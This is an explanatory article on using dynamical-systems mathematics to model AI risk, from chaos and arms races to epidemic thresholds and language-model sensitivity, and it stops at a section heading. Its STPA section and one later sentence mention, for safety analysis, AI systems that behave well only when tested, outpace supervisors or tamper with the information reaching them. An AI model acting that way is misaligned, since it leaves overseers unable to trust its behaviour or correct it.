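# Complex-systems and dynamical models of AI risk

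## What do feedback, attractor and chaos mean?

A dynamical model describes mathematically how something changes over time. Meteorologists use such models to forecast the weather, and ecologists use them to study animal populations. Researchers have begun to use the same mathematics to study risks from artificial intelligence (AI). They ask whether a language model's behaviour stays stable over a long exchange, what happens when many AI agents react to one another, how fast AI systems could improve if they help build their successors, and where a race between developers might end. The theory has exact concepts for runaway growth, for states that persist under disturbance and for small causes with large effects. Popular accounts blur most of these concepts, especially chaos, and a worked example is the quickest way to clarify them.

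### State, rule and parameter

A dynamical system is a set of quantities, called the state, and a rule for how they change over time. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and the rule comes from Newton's laws. Most rules also contain parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed while the state changes, such as the pendulum's length. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, treated each possible state as a point in a space with one axis per quantity, so that a system's history becomes the path of a moving point.

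The example here has a single quantity and a single parameter. It is the logistic map:

x → r·x·(1 − x)

Here x can represent the size of an insect population, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r its growth rate. Applying the rule once to this year's population gives next year's. The ecologist May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, used this equation to show how much variety a one-line rule can produce.

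### Attractors, basins and bifurcations

If x starts at 0.2 and r = 2.8, the next value is 2.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.448, followed by 0.692, 0.596, 0.674 and 0.615. The values jump above and below 0.643 by ever smaller amounts and settle there.

That number is a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Solving x = r·x·(1 − x) gives x = 1 − 1/r, which is 0.643 when r = 2.8. Zero is also a fixed point, since an extinct population stays extinct. Whether a population settles at a fixed point depends on whether small deviations from it grow or shrink. Each step multiplies a small deviation by roughly the slope of the curve at the fixed point, which is 2 − r at the nonzero one. When r = 2.8 the slope is −0.8, so a population 0.010 too high is about 0.008 too low a year later and about 0.0064 too high the year after that. The deviation dies out, so the fixed point is called stable. It is stable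 for any r between 1 and 3, because the slope then lies between 1 and −1.

An attractor is a state, cycle or set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. At r = 2.8, the basin of 0.643 is everything strictly between 0 and 1. A start at 0.99 leads to 0.643, but from 1.01 the value turns negative at the next step and then falls towards minus infinity, which May interprets as extinction. These two starts are only 0.02 apart but lead to different outcomes, even though the system is not chaotic at this value of r. A small push can change the long-run outcome when a system is near the edge of a basin, but it has little effect in the interior.

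When r is raised to 3.2, the fixed point moves to 0.6875 and the slope there becomes −1.2, so each step enlarges a small deviation from it. The population ends up alternating between 0.513 one year and 0.799 the next. This two-year cycle is the new attractor. It replaces the fixed point at r = 3 through a bifurcation, which is a change in the number or stability of attractors when a parameter passes a critical value. As r rises further, the cycle doubles to four values at about 3.45 and eight at about 3.54. The doublings then come at smaller and smaller increases in r until the chaotic region begins at about 3.57.

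The bifurcation at r = 3 is a gentle one. At r = 3.01 the two values of the cycle differ by only 0.07, and lowering r again restores the old fixed point. A tipping point is harsher: a critical value beyond which a system leaves its present attractor, often abruptly and without an easy way back. The logistic map has one at r = 4. Up to that value a population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. At r = 4.01 the top of the curve pokes slightly above 1, and a path that lands close to 0.5 overshoots the range and runs away to minus infinity, typically within a few dozen steps. Turning r back down to 3.9 does nothing for a path that has already left. (Many of the tipping points that worry climate scientists have another mechanism, the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear.)

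### Feedback and delay

The population overshoots because of feedback. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and either strengthens the first change (a reinforcing loop) or weakens it (a balancing loop).

Savings at 10 per cent interest are a reinforcing loop. A balance of 100 becomes 110, then 121, and doubles about every seven years, because a larger balance earns more interest. Growth is faster still if the percentage growth rate also rises with the amount. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. It reaches 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99, and infinity at time 1. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before time 1.

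A temperature controller is an example of a balancing loop. Suppose a room is at 15 degrees, the target is 20, and the controller closes half of the gap every minute. The temperature rises to 17.5, 18.75 and then 19.4, and approaches the target without passing it. If the controller instead works from a reading that is three minutes old, the room keeps warming by 2.5 degrees a minute while the controller responds to the original 15. The temperature passes 20 after two minutes and peaks at 26.25. The cooling then overshoots to 12.5, and the next peak is 28.9. With a reading only one minute old, the temperature overshoots to 21.25 and then settles. The correction is equally strong in all three cases, so it is the three-minute delay that turns a steadying loop into one that makes the temperature swing more and more widely.

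The logistic map contains both loops. The factor r·x is reinforcing, since more insects lay more eggs, and the factor 1 − x is balancing, since crowding holds numbers down. But crowding this year cuts the population only next year, and that delay produces the overshoot. In the continuous-time version of the map, where crowding acts at once, the population rises to its limit and never passes it, however high the growth rate. To study many loops together, people usually build a system dynamics model, a simulation in which stocks (amounts, like the heat in the room) and flows (rates, like the output of the heater) affect one another through feedback.

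### Chaos and the prediction horizon

At r = 4 the population neither settles nor repeats. The table follows two populations that differ at the start by one millionth.

| Step | First population | Second population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.58542 | 0.58538 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.1487 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.0107 | 0.0068 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
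| 20 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

The difference roughly doubles at each step. After twenty doublings, a difference of one millionth grows to about 1, which is enough to fill the whole range, and from then on the two histories are unrelated. This is called sensitivity to initial conditions, which means that two almost identical starting points lead to very different later states.

The growth is uneven. At step 11 both populations are close to 0.5, where the curve is nearly flat, so the next step shrinks the difference from 0.0026 to 0.0001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) points out that chaotic systems generally have regions where uncertainty shrinks for a while, and that forecasts starting there are unusually good.

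*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (Caprara and Vulpiani, 2016) explains the doubling with an even simpler rule: double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole-number part. In binary notation, this moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the one that crosses the point. Someone who knows the first 20 binary digits of the starting value can therefore say roughly where the system will be for about 20 steps, but no further, because the later states depend on digits that nobody measured. The substitution x = sin²(πθ) turns the logistic map at r = 4 into this same rule, applied to θ.

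The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures this separation. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearby paths move apart, so that a small initial difference δ₀ grows after t steps to about

δ₀·e^(λt)

In a map with one variable, λ is the average logarithm of the slope's absolute value along the path. At r = 2.8, λ is ln 0.8, or about −0.22, so differences die out. At r = 4, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

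Chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour of a deterministic system in which small differences grow exponentially. Its usual sign is a positive Lyapunov exponent (λ) in a bounded system. Two savings accounts with different balances, both earning 10 per cent a year, also drift apart exponentially, with λ = ln 1.1, but they are not chaotic because the balances grow without limit. Chaos needs both stretching, which separates neighbouring paths, and folding, which keeps bringing them back into the same region. Beyond this there is no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several candidates and a counterexample to each.

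A limit on forecasting follows directly. Suppose that the first measurement has an error δ₀ and the forecast is useful as long as its error stays below Δ. The forecast fails at the time T when δ₀·e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ₀)

At r = 4, with a starting error of one millionth and a tolerated error of 0.1, T is about 16.6 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely raises T to about 26.6. Each further thousandfold improvement also adds only ln(1000)/λ, or about ten steps, because T depends on the logarithm of the starting error. If errors grew in proportion to time, a thousandfold improvement would make T a thousand times longer.

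The orbits of the planets show the same arithmetic on a larger scale. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres after 100 million, a factor of ten every 10 million years. Knowing the Earth's position to 15 millimetres would thus extend the forecast by only 30 million years. The inner Solar System is chaotic, but astronomers can still compute its motion precisely for tens of millions of years, so the word "chaotic" means little without the rate at which errors grow.

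The formula is also limited to very small errors and a single typical rate of growth. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive it in *Predictability* and devote much of their review to cases where it misleads. According to *Predictability in the large*, the horizon may be unrelated to the largest Lyapunov exponent in systems that change on many time scales at once, such as a turbulent fluid. An error in the position of a small eddy may grow very fast but stop once it is as large as the eddy, long before it spoils a forecast of the main current.

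The formula also does not cover errors in the rule itself. The logistic map is chaotic at r = 3.82 but settles into a three-year cycle at r = 3.83, so someone who knew r only to within 0.01 could not tell which to expect. Structural model error, which comes from using the wrong equations, is worse because better measurements cannot remove it.

### Chaos, complexity and randomness

"Chaotic" and "complex" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The logistic map is chaotic but simple, with one variable and a one-line rule. A complex system has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by studying each part separately, and it need not be chaotic. A power grid, for example, is complex but runs in a steady state on most days. Complex and chaotic systems can also be hard to predict for different reasons. When a system has very many parts, as Boffetta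 and colleagues note, nobody can handle the data needed to describe even one state in full. The state of a chaotic system with few variables takes only a few numbers to describe, but errors in their last decimal places limit prediction.

In a chaotic system, unlike a random process, the present state fixes the next one, so a rerun from exactly the same start gives exactly the same history. Caprara and Vulpiani distinguish determinism, which concerns how nature behaves, from predictability, which concerns what people can compute. Chaos is therefore no evidence against determinism, although eminent scientists have claimed otherwise.

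Chaos and randomness can look alike in data. May observed that near r = 4 the map produces numbers not very different from a series of coin flips, so wild swings in an animal census may come from a fixed law rather than from the weather or bad counting. May also checked how often this happens, using ecologists' fits of a related equation to 24 natural insect populations and four laboratory ones. The natural populations mostly came out as stable, while the laboratory populations tended to oscillate or be chaotic. May treated these results as tentative, since reducing a population's whole environment to two parameters "may do great violence to the reality". Any field that borrows these equations also needs measurements to tell whether the real system is in the chaotic range, since an equation can behave chaotically even if the system it describes does not.

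Much about a chaotic system is still predictable. At r = 4, nobody can forecast the population 50 years ahead from a measurement accurate to six decimal places, but the population will be above 0.9 in about 20 per cent of years and between 0.45 and 0.55 in only about 6 per cent. These long-run frequencies are the same for almost every starting point. They relate to the population in a given year roughly as climate relates to weather.

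### What a model is for

A dynamical model can do four different jobs, and one that fails at the first may still be good at another.

Forecasting is the most demanding use of a model, because it requires the right equations, measured parameters, a measured starting state and a horizon long enough to be useful. Weather services meet these conditions for some days ahead. They run their models from many slightly different starting states and report, for instance, that rain falls in 30 per cent of the runs.

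A dynamical model can explain a mechanism even if it is too crude to make forecasts. Lorenz used three equations for a heated fluid to show that perfectly steady heating can produce irregular motion, though the equations were far too crude to forecast any real fluid. Whether such an explanation applies to a real system depends on whether that system contains the same loops and delays as the model.

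A dynamical model can be used to warn of a threshold. Someone who knows that a stable population begins to oscillate when the growth parameter r reaches 3 can act on that without predicting the population in any given year. The warning is useful only if there is evidence that the threshold exists in the real system and some way to tell how close the system is to it.

It can also supply an analogy. May called some uses of the logistic map "abstractly metaphorical", such as using it to picture how a smooth flow becomes turbulent. An analogy can help a researcher decide what to look for, but it doesn't support any particular date, rate or probability.

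## What has this mathematics done for safety and security?

Researchers have applied dynamical models to dangerous systems for about a century. They have modelled arms races, computer viruses, blackouts and the control of machines. Their results range from mathematical proofs to a theory of war based on two years of data. Many models of AI risk borrow from this work, so its record gives some idea of what to expect from them.

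### Arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and Quaker who also worked on the mathematics of weather. While serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, Richardson began to write equations for the causes of war. They describe two hostile countries whose levels of arms are x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. Each country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and k and l measure how strongly the two countries react. Each arms more slowly the more arms it already has, because arms are expensive and tiring to maintain, and a and b measure this "fatigue". The constants g and h stand for grievances, which make a country arm faster whatever its rival does. The two countries' reactions to each other form a reinforcing loop, and each country's fatigue forms a balancing loop.

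A short calculation shows which loops win. At an equilibrium both rates are zero. Let X and Y be the deviations of x and y from that equilibrium. The grievances then cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. If both deviations grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt), substituting them into the two equations gives (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

This quadratic always has two real roots. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab > kl, the product is positive, so both roots are negative and every deviation dies out. If ab < kl, one root is positive and the deviation grows exponentially. The arms race is therefore stable when fatigue outweighs reaction. Since only the products ab and kl matter, a very reactive country does not cause a runaway race if its rival reacts weakly enough.

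Suppose that k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, with time in years. If both countries start with no arms, each has 6.3 after one year and 8.6 after two, and levels off at the equilibrium of 10. If the reaction and fatigue coefficients are swapped, so that k = l = 2 and a = b = 1, each has 17 after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three. This growth is smooth and easy to predict, so it is not chaotic.

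An arms race can run away even when neither country has a grievance. With the same strong reactions but g = h = −10, which describes two contented countries, the model has an unstable equilibrium at 10. If both countries start at 9, they disarm completely in a little over two years, but if both start at 11, they reach 30 after three years. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

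Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, goes through the calculation. It treats France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and assumes that both sides have the same reaction and fatigue. The yearly increase in the four countries' combined budget is then a linear function of that budget. Richardson's four data points lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year, on which the increase is zero at a budget of about £195 million. Above that level spending should grow, and below it spending should fall. The actual budget for 1909 was £199.2 million. Solving the fitted equation from that figure gives the right-hand column below.

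| Year | Actual combined budget (£ million) | Fitted equation (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 203.7 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 213.1 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 232.5 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 272.9 |

The match is good but proves little. Richardson obtained the line from these same five budgets, so the right-hand column is not a forecast. The match is also sensitive to the threshold. The distance from the threshold grows about 18-fold in four years, so raising the threshold from 195 to 196 would lower the figure for 1913 by about £18 million.

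A close fit also doesn't show that the countries were reacting to each other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that spending would grow exponentially too if each country's own arms industry were driving it up, or if both countries were responding to a third. Richardson never said exactly what x and y stand for, so later researchers have chosen among budgets, warheads and shares of national income. Even the choice of exchange rate can change the result. Smith concludes that the evidence for stable equations of this kind is limited. India and Pakistan, one of the better cases, showed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became nuclear powers.

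Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, tested the model on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, using a database of news events to measure hostility. One of the model's important predictions failed, and they judged the equations to be of limited use for describing escalation. Smith objects that they take the equations very literally, whereas many economists treat them as an organising idea, like supply and demand curves. But nobody can refute an organising idea or use it to predict a date or a threshold.

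Small changes in the assumptions also matter a great deal. Beckmann and colleagues examine a version in which each country reacts to increases in its rival's arms rather than to their level. The race then settles whenever both countries answer an increase with a smaller one, regardless of how reaction compares with fatigue. Richardson also considered a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals. He rejected it because that race can never run away, and real arms races do occur. All three versions express the idea that countries arm because their rivals do, but they give different conditions for when this is dangerous, which makes them a clear case of structural model error.

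Adding a country can also make the system unstable. Suppose every country has a fatigue of 1.5 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 1. Any two of them are stable together, because 1.5 × 1.5 is more than 1 × 1. But three together are unstable, which studying only the pairs would not reveal. Each country now reacts to two rivals, and its total reaction of 2 exceeds its fatigue of 1.5.

### Chaos as a model of war

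Richardson's equations have no term for war. He suggested that exponential growth in arms could lead to war, but noted that historians mention arms races before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

In 1984 the physicist Alvin Saperstein proposed chaos in a model of military spending as a different sign of approaching war. In his model, a country's spending, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, follows the logistic map, first rising and then falling as its rival's spending the year before increases. As the countries react more strongly to each other, their spending goes from steady to cyclical to chaotic, and Saperstein took the onset of chaos to mark the outbreak of war. On this view, war is a "breakdown in predictability", in which a faulty radar or a disobedient officer can have enormous consequences. *Can You Calculate the Unpredictable?*, a 1985 newspaper article by Dembart,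 reports Saperstein's hope that a better version of the model would let governments foresee chaotic regions and avoid them.

The two models thus link war to opposite patterns of arms spending. In Richardson's model, spending before a war follows a smooth, predictable curve, while in Saperstein's it becomes unpredictable but stays within fixed bounds. Saperstein's equations include no mechanism by which irregular spending leads to war.

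Saperstein tested the model on the 1930s arms races of France, Britain and the Soviet Union with Germany and Italy. *Chaos theory and social science* (Faber and Koppelaar, 1995) reviewed the test. Saperstein estimated each of the twelve equations from only two observations, which is enough to calculate a parameter but leaves no data to check the equation against. Ten of the equations fell in the stable range. The equation for Soviet spending in response to Italy's fell in the range of regular cycles, and the one for Soviet spending in response to Germany's was chaotic. The model therefore classed Germany's races with Britain and France as stable, although those countries were the first of the group to go to war. Saperstein also did not check whether chaotic races end in war more often than others.

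Faber and Koppelaar argue more generally that an equation in which each side's spending raises the other's can fit the data well whether both countries want to dominate or both only want to avoid being dominated. The right policy depends on which is true, and we can't tell which from how well the equation fits. This criticism also applies to Richardson's work. Chaos in international relations remains possible, but nobody has yet shown that it is a warning sign of war.

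### Computer viruses

Epidemiologists have much better data than students of war, because infections are common and people can count them. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, applied the standard equations of epidemiology to computer viruses in 1991. Suppose that N computers each have c contacts on average, through shared disks or a network. The number of infected machines, I, then changes at the rate

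dI/dt = βcI(1 − I/N) − δI

Here β is the rate at which an infected machine infects any one contact, and δ is the rate at which owners find and remove the virus. The equation has the same form as the continuous-time version of the logistic map. The infection spreads faster as more machines catch it, then slows as fewer healthy machines remain.

When few machines are infected, the bracket is close to 1 and the infection grows at the rate βc − δ. It spreads if βc is larger than δ and dies out if βc is smaller, so the epidemic threshold is β/δ = 1/c. Defenders can therefore eliminate a virus without preventing every infection, provided they remove it faster than it spreads. If each machine has 5 contacts and β is 0.02 per day, an infected machine passes the virus on about once every ten days. If owners take 20 days on average to find it, half of all machines end up infected, since the equation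 settles at I/N = 1 − δ/(βc). If they take 8 days, the number of infections shrinks by about 2.5 per cent a day to zero.

IBM had records that could be used to check this. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) draws on six years of reports from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large American companies. Of the thousands of viruses that existed, fewer than 10 per cent had appeared in a real incident in this population, and ten viruses caused over two thirds of all incidents. The threshold can explain this, because a virus below it soon dies out.

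The simplest version of the model did badly in other respects. It predicts exponential growth at first, and a high level of infection for any virus well above the threshold. If a virus spreads five times as fast as people remove it, 80 per cent of machines should end up infected. But the common viruses took months or years to spread and never reached more than a small percentage of computers. Kephart and White proposed explanations for both facts in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993). People mostly swap software within small groups, where an infection soon reaches machines that already have it. And companies that find one infected machine tend to check its neighbours, which removes infections in clusters. Both explanations are plausible, but Kephart and White added them after seeing the data. The second also suggested a defence that required few resources and worked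 well in practice.

White and colleagues at IBM also predicted in 1994 that viruses in the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, would go on spreading while viruses that attach themselves to program files declined. Around 1990 file viruses had caused about half of all incidents and boot viruses most of the others. Windows was then replacing the older system DOS. In laboratory tests, Windows often failed to start on a machine with a file virus, so the owner had to remove the infection, but it ran normally with most boot viruses. In the model, Windows had raised δ for file viruses alone. By the middle of 1995 boot viruses caused nearly 90 per cent of incidents. The forecast is less impressive than it sounds because the trend had begun before 1994, but the group had identified the cause of the trend and tested it by experiment. They had hoped to credit antivirus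 software, but it detected both kinds of virus and so could not explain the change.

Their data were also useful during the scare over the Michelangelo virus, which was set to destroy data on 6 March 1992. Experts quoted in the news warned of hundreds of thousands of ruined systems, and then of millions. IBM's records showed that the virus was rare, and the group estimated that ordinary hardware faults would destroy about as many hard disks that day as the virus would. The disaster did not happen. Reports of viruses of all kinds did rise sharply beforehand because people everywhere had bought antivirus software and were looking for them, which shows that reported incidents can rise suddenly without an increase in the danger.

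Kephart and White's threshold assumes that all machines have roughly the same number of contacts, but real networks have hubs. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, derives a threshold for any pattern of connections, β/δ = 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. Λ is roughly the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. In a star of 100 computers around a single server, the average machine has about two contacts, so the older formula puts the threshold at about 0.5. But there are 100 two-step routes from the server to a computer and back, which is a factor of 10 per step, so Λ is 10 and the threshold is 0.1. A virus with β/δ = 0.2 would die out according to the older formula, but it can persist in the star because the other computers keep reinfecting the server.

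Chakrabarti and colleagues tested their formula by simulating infections on maps of real and artificial networks, including a map of 11,461 Internet nodes. These simulations show that the formula follows from the model's assumptions about infection and cure, which real attackers may not follow. Evidence from real outbreaks is more limited. *Computer Virus Propagation Models* compares a model of self-spreading worms with the Internet's behaviour during several outbreaks and reports that the model accurately describes some of the observed effects.

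### Failures that pass between networks

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled how failures spread between two such networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature*. Their example was the blackout that spread across most of Italy in September 2003. In the model, when a power station shuts down, the communication nodes that depend on it fail, which cuts off more power stations. This repeats until no more nodes fail or none are left.

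The model has two rules. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected part of its own network, and only if its partner in the other network works. Take a single network first, with random links and c links per node on average. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the share that still work at the end. A surviving node has at least one link to the working part with probability 1 − e^(−cP), so

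P = p(1 − e^(−cP))

In a linked pair each node needs such a connection in both networks, which squares the bracket:

P = p(1 − e^(−cP))²

The square changes how the system fails. With 4 links per node, a single network shrinks gradually as nodes fail, and the main connected part disappears only when 75 per cent of the nodes are gone. In the linked pair, initial damage to 30 per cent of the nodes leaves 56 per cent working, and damage to 38 per cent leaves 37 per cent working. Damage to 39 per cent leaves no main part at all, because the working state has vanished in a fold bifurcation. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that uneven networks with a few large hubs, which withstand random damage very well on their own, become more fragile when they depend on each other, because a hub in one network may have a poorly connected partner in the other.

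In the model, two sturdy networks could form a fragile whole, but the model left out how electricity behaves. When a line in a real grid fails, its current shifts at once to other lines and may overload one that is hundreds of kilometres away. In 2017 Mert Korkali and colleagues compared the abstract model with simulations that included these flows, and with communication systems that help operators limit the damage. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the power and communication networks made blackouts less severe, the opposite of what the abstract model implies. In the same year Yang Yang, Takashi Nishikawa and Adilson Motter simulated the North American grid under many conditions. They found that a small, central part was vulnerable to cascades, and that large cascades were much more likely to start from failures close to that part.

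Both of these later studies also relied on simulation, but their power-flow equations come from physics and engineers check them every day. The abstract model had raised a good question, but the answer depended on details it lacked. The danger of a link depends partly on what passes along it. A link that only creates dependence spreads failure, while one that also carries information can help contain it.

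### Proofs for machines

Control engineers know their machine's equations and choose some of them, so they can often prove that the machine is safe instead of relying on simulation. Their main tool for this is the Lyapunov function, named, like the Lyapunov exponent, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It assigns each state of the machine a number, V, which is smallest at the target and larger further away. If V can never increase, a machine that starts with a low V can never reach a state with a high one.

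Take a robot arm that a controller holds near position 0. Let x be its position and v its speed, and suppose that

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x − 0.5v

The term −x pulls the arm back towards 0, and the term −0.5v slows it down. Let V = ½x² + ½v², which resembles the arm's energy. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate xv + v(−x − 0.5v) = −0.5v², which is never positive, so V never increases. If the arm starts at x = 0.6 with v = 0.8, then V = 0.5. From then on ½x² cannot exceed 0.5, so the arm stays between −1 and 1 and will not hit a wall at 1.2.

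This argument works without calculating the arm's path. It covers every starting point where V is 0.5 or less, which means infinitely many paths, more than any number of test runs could check. The hard part is usually finding a suitable V, because there is no general method for complicated machines.

A stability proof holds only as long as its equations describe the system. The temperature controller that closes half of the gap to its target every minute has a simple Lyapunov function, the square of the gap, which falls to a quarter of its value each minute. If the temperature reading is three minutes old, the square of the gap grows from one swing to the next, and the proof no longer applies, even though the controller is the same. Engineers guard against this by proving that the function falls for a range of delays, loads and disturbances, but they still have to know the range.

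### Accidents as failures of control

No one can write such equations for an airline or a hospital, but engineers can still look for the feedback loops. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. In the overheated room, for example, the thermometer, heater and controller all worked as designed. The Boeing 737 MAX is another example. Boeing argued to regulators that one of the plane's new subsystems had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

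The engineer Nancy Leveson built the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of accidents, on this idea. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a regulator, acts on a process, receives information back from it, and decides what to do using a "process model", its picture of how the process works. An accident happens when this loop fails to keep the process within safe limits. This can happen even when no part is broken, for example because a signal arrives late or the process model is outdated.

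System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the matching method for finding hazards in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draw the control loops and examine each control action. An action can be unsafe in four ways. For example, an operator may fail to give an AI agent a shutdown command when it is needed, give the command while the agent is doing something vital, give it too late, or let the agent restart too soon. The analysts then work out how each of these could happen.

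*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It examines each part of a single loop in which people supervise a system that contains an advanced AI. The supervisors may misjudge the AI because it behaved well only while they were testing it. The AI may act faster than they can respond, or tamper with the information that reaches them. They may also know they should switch it off but be unwilling to, because their organisation has come to depend on it. The paper produces a table of prompts that a safety engineer can work through for a particular product.

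Barrett and colleagues also describe how control decays. After a long period without accidents, people conclude that the precautions were unnecessary and relax them, until some small event exposes several weaknesses at once. In dynamical terms, this is a balancing loop with a long delay. Accidents make people more cautious, but that caution fades when there are none, so the danger builds up while the safety record looks best. Regular audits can shorten the delay because they show the state of the controls before an accident happens.

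There is still little evidence that the method works for AI. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated their table on one invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI agents search chat messages for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to use. They did not compare it with other methods, and they say that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. However, they cite a study by Simon Mylius in which STPA revealed causes of failure in an AI system that less structured methods might miss. STPA also gives no probabilities, so an engineer can use it to identify a path to disaster but not to estimate how likely it is. The analysis leaves out self-improving systems and groups of interacting agents.

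Researchers disagree about how far such methods extend to much more powerful AI. Kroll and colleagues reject discussion of hypothetical future systems as a distraction from how harm arises in real ones. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open, but point out that the analysis would be useful even if it failed, because engineers who cannot draw a working control loop for a planned system would have a reason not to build it.

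### Which of these cases does AI resemble?

The table sets each use beside the question about AI that most resembles it.

| Use | Source of the equations | Available data | Result so far | Similar question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov functions | Physics and the engineer's own design | As many tests as needed | Proofs within stated limits | Can a robot's controller keep it within bounds? |
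| Virus epidemics | Rates of infection and removal | Six years of incident reports | A useful threshold and one successful forecast | Can harmful instructions spread among AI agents? |
| Linked networks | Simplified rules, later physics | Simulations and a few large blackouts | A mechanism whose effect depends on details | Do AI services that rely on each other fail together? |
| STPA | None; a diagram of control loops | Past accidents | Hazards found, without probabilities | Can people keep control of an AI product? |
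| Arms races | Assumption | A few races, with one budget a year | Fits that broke down, and no tested warning of war | Where does a race between AI developers end? |

Richardson's career shows that mathematical skill does not explain the differences. As Smith notes, every symbol in Richardson's equations for fluids stood for something instruments could measure. But in his work on war, Richardson had to guess what the symbols stood for.

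AI meets some of the conditions for success unusually well. The developers of a language model know its equations exactly, since they have all its parameters, and they can restart it from the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. But these equations determine the model's next word, and no one has a formula that separates harmful strings of words from harmless ones. A Lyapunov function needs such a formula, because it has to be low in safe states and high in dangerous ones. A robot arm's position is enough to define one, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI agent with access to email and a bank account.

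Repeated measurement is the more promising route. A researcher can run a model, or a group of agents, thousands of times and record how often something goes wrong, much as IBM recorded infections. These numbers will go out of date quickly, because AI developers release new models every few months, whereas Windows took several years to change the rates at which viruses spread. An AI system, unlike a computer virus, might also behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the measured rate too low where the danger is greatest.

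Modeling the largest AI risks is closer to modeling war. There has been only one race to build advanced AI, it is still under way, and the people in it read the forecasts and respond to them. Researchers can count chips and budgets as Richardson counted military spending, and may well find a smooth curve. But developers could produce the same curve by reacting to each other or to their customers, so researchers would need separate evidence to show which.

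## Do small differences grow inside language models?

Researchers can rerun a language model, unlike an arms race, so they can test directly whether it is sensitive to initial conditions. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and found that very small changes often lead to a different text, but they disagree about whether this is chaos.

### Text generation as a dynamical system

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The text so far, including the user's prompt, is the context. The network represents each token of the context as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a few dozen layers, which transform and mix them. The numbers inside the layers are called activations. The network uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token,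 adds it to the end of the context and repeats the computation.

The state of this system is the context and the activations. The rule is the trained network and the method for picking the next token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the token with the highest score, so in principle the same prompt gives the same text every time. Chat products usually pick a token at random instead, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often a token other than the top one is picked, and greedy decoding corresponds to temperature 0.

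Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a language model, unlike textbook systems, never returns to an earlier state, because its context grows with every token. When researchers say that a model has fallen into a loop, they mean only that its recent tokens repeat.

Inside the layers, a slightly different input usually gives a slightly different output. Picking the highest-scoring token then discards almost all of this detail. A change of 0.1 in either score has no effect on the text if the two best tokens score 9.1 and 8.7, but it can replace one word with another if they score 9.10 and 9.09. The new word then becomes part of the context from which the network computes every later token.

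### Rounding errors and near-ties

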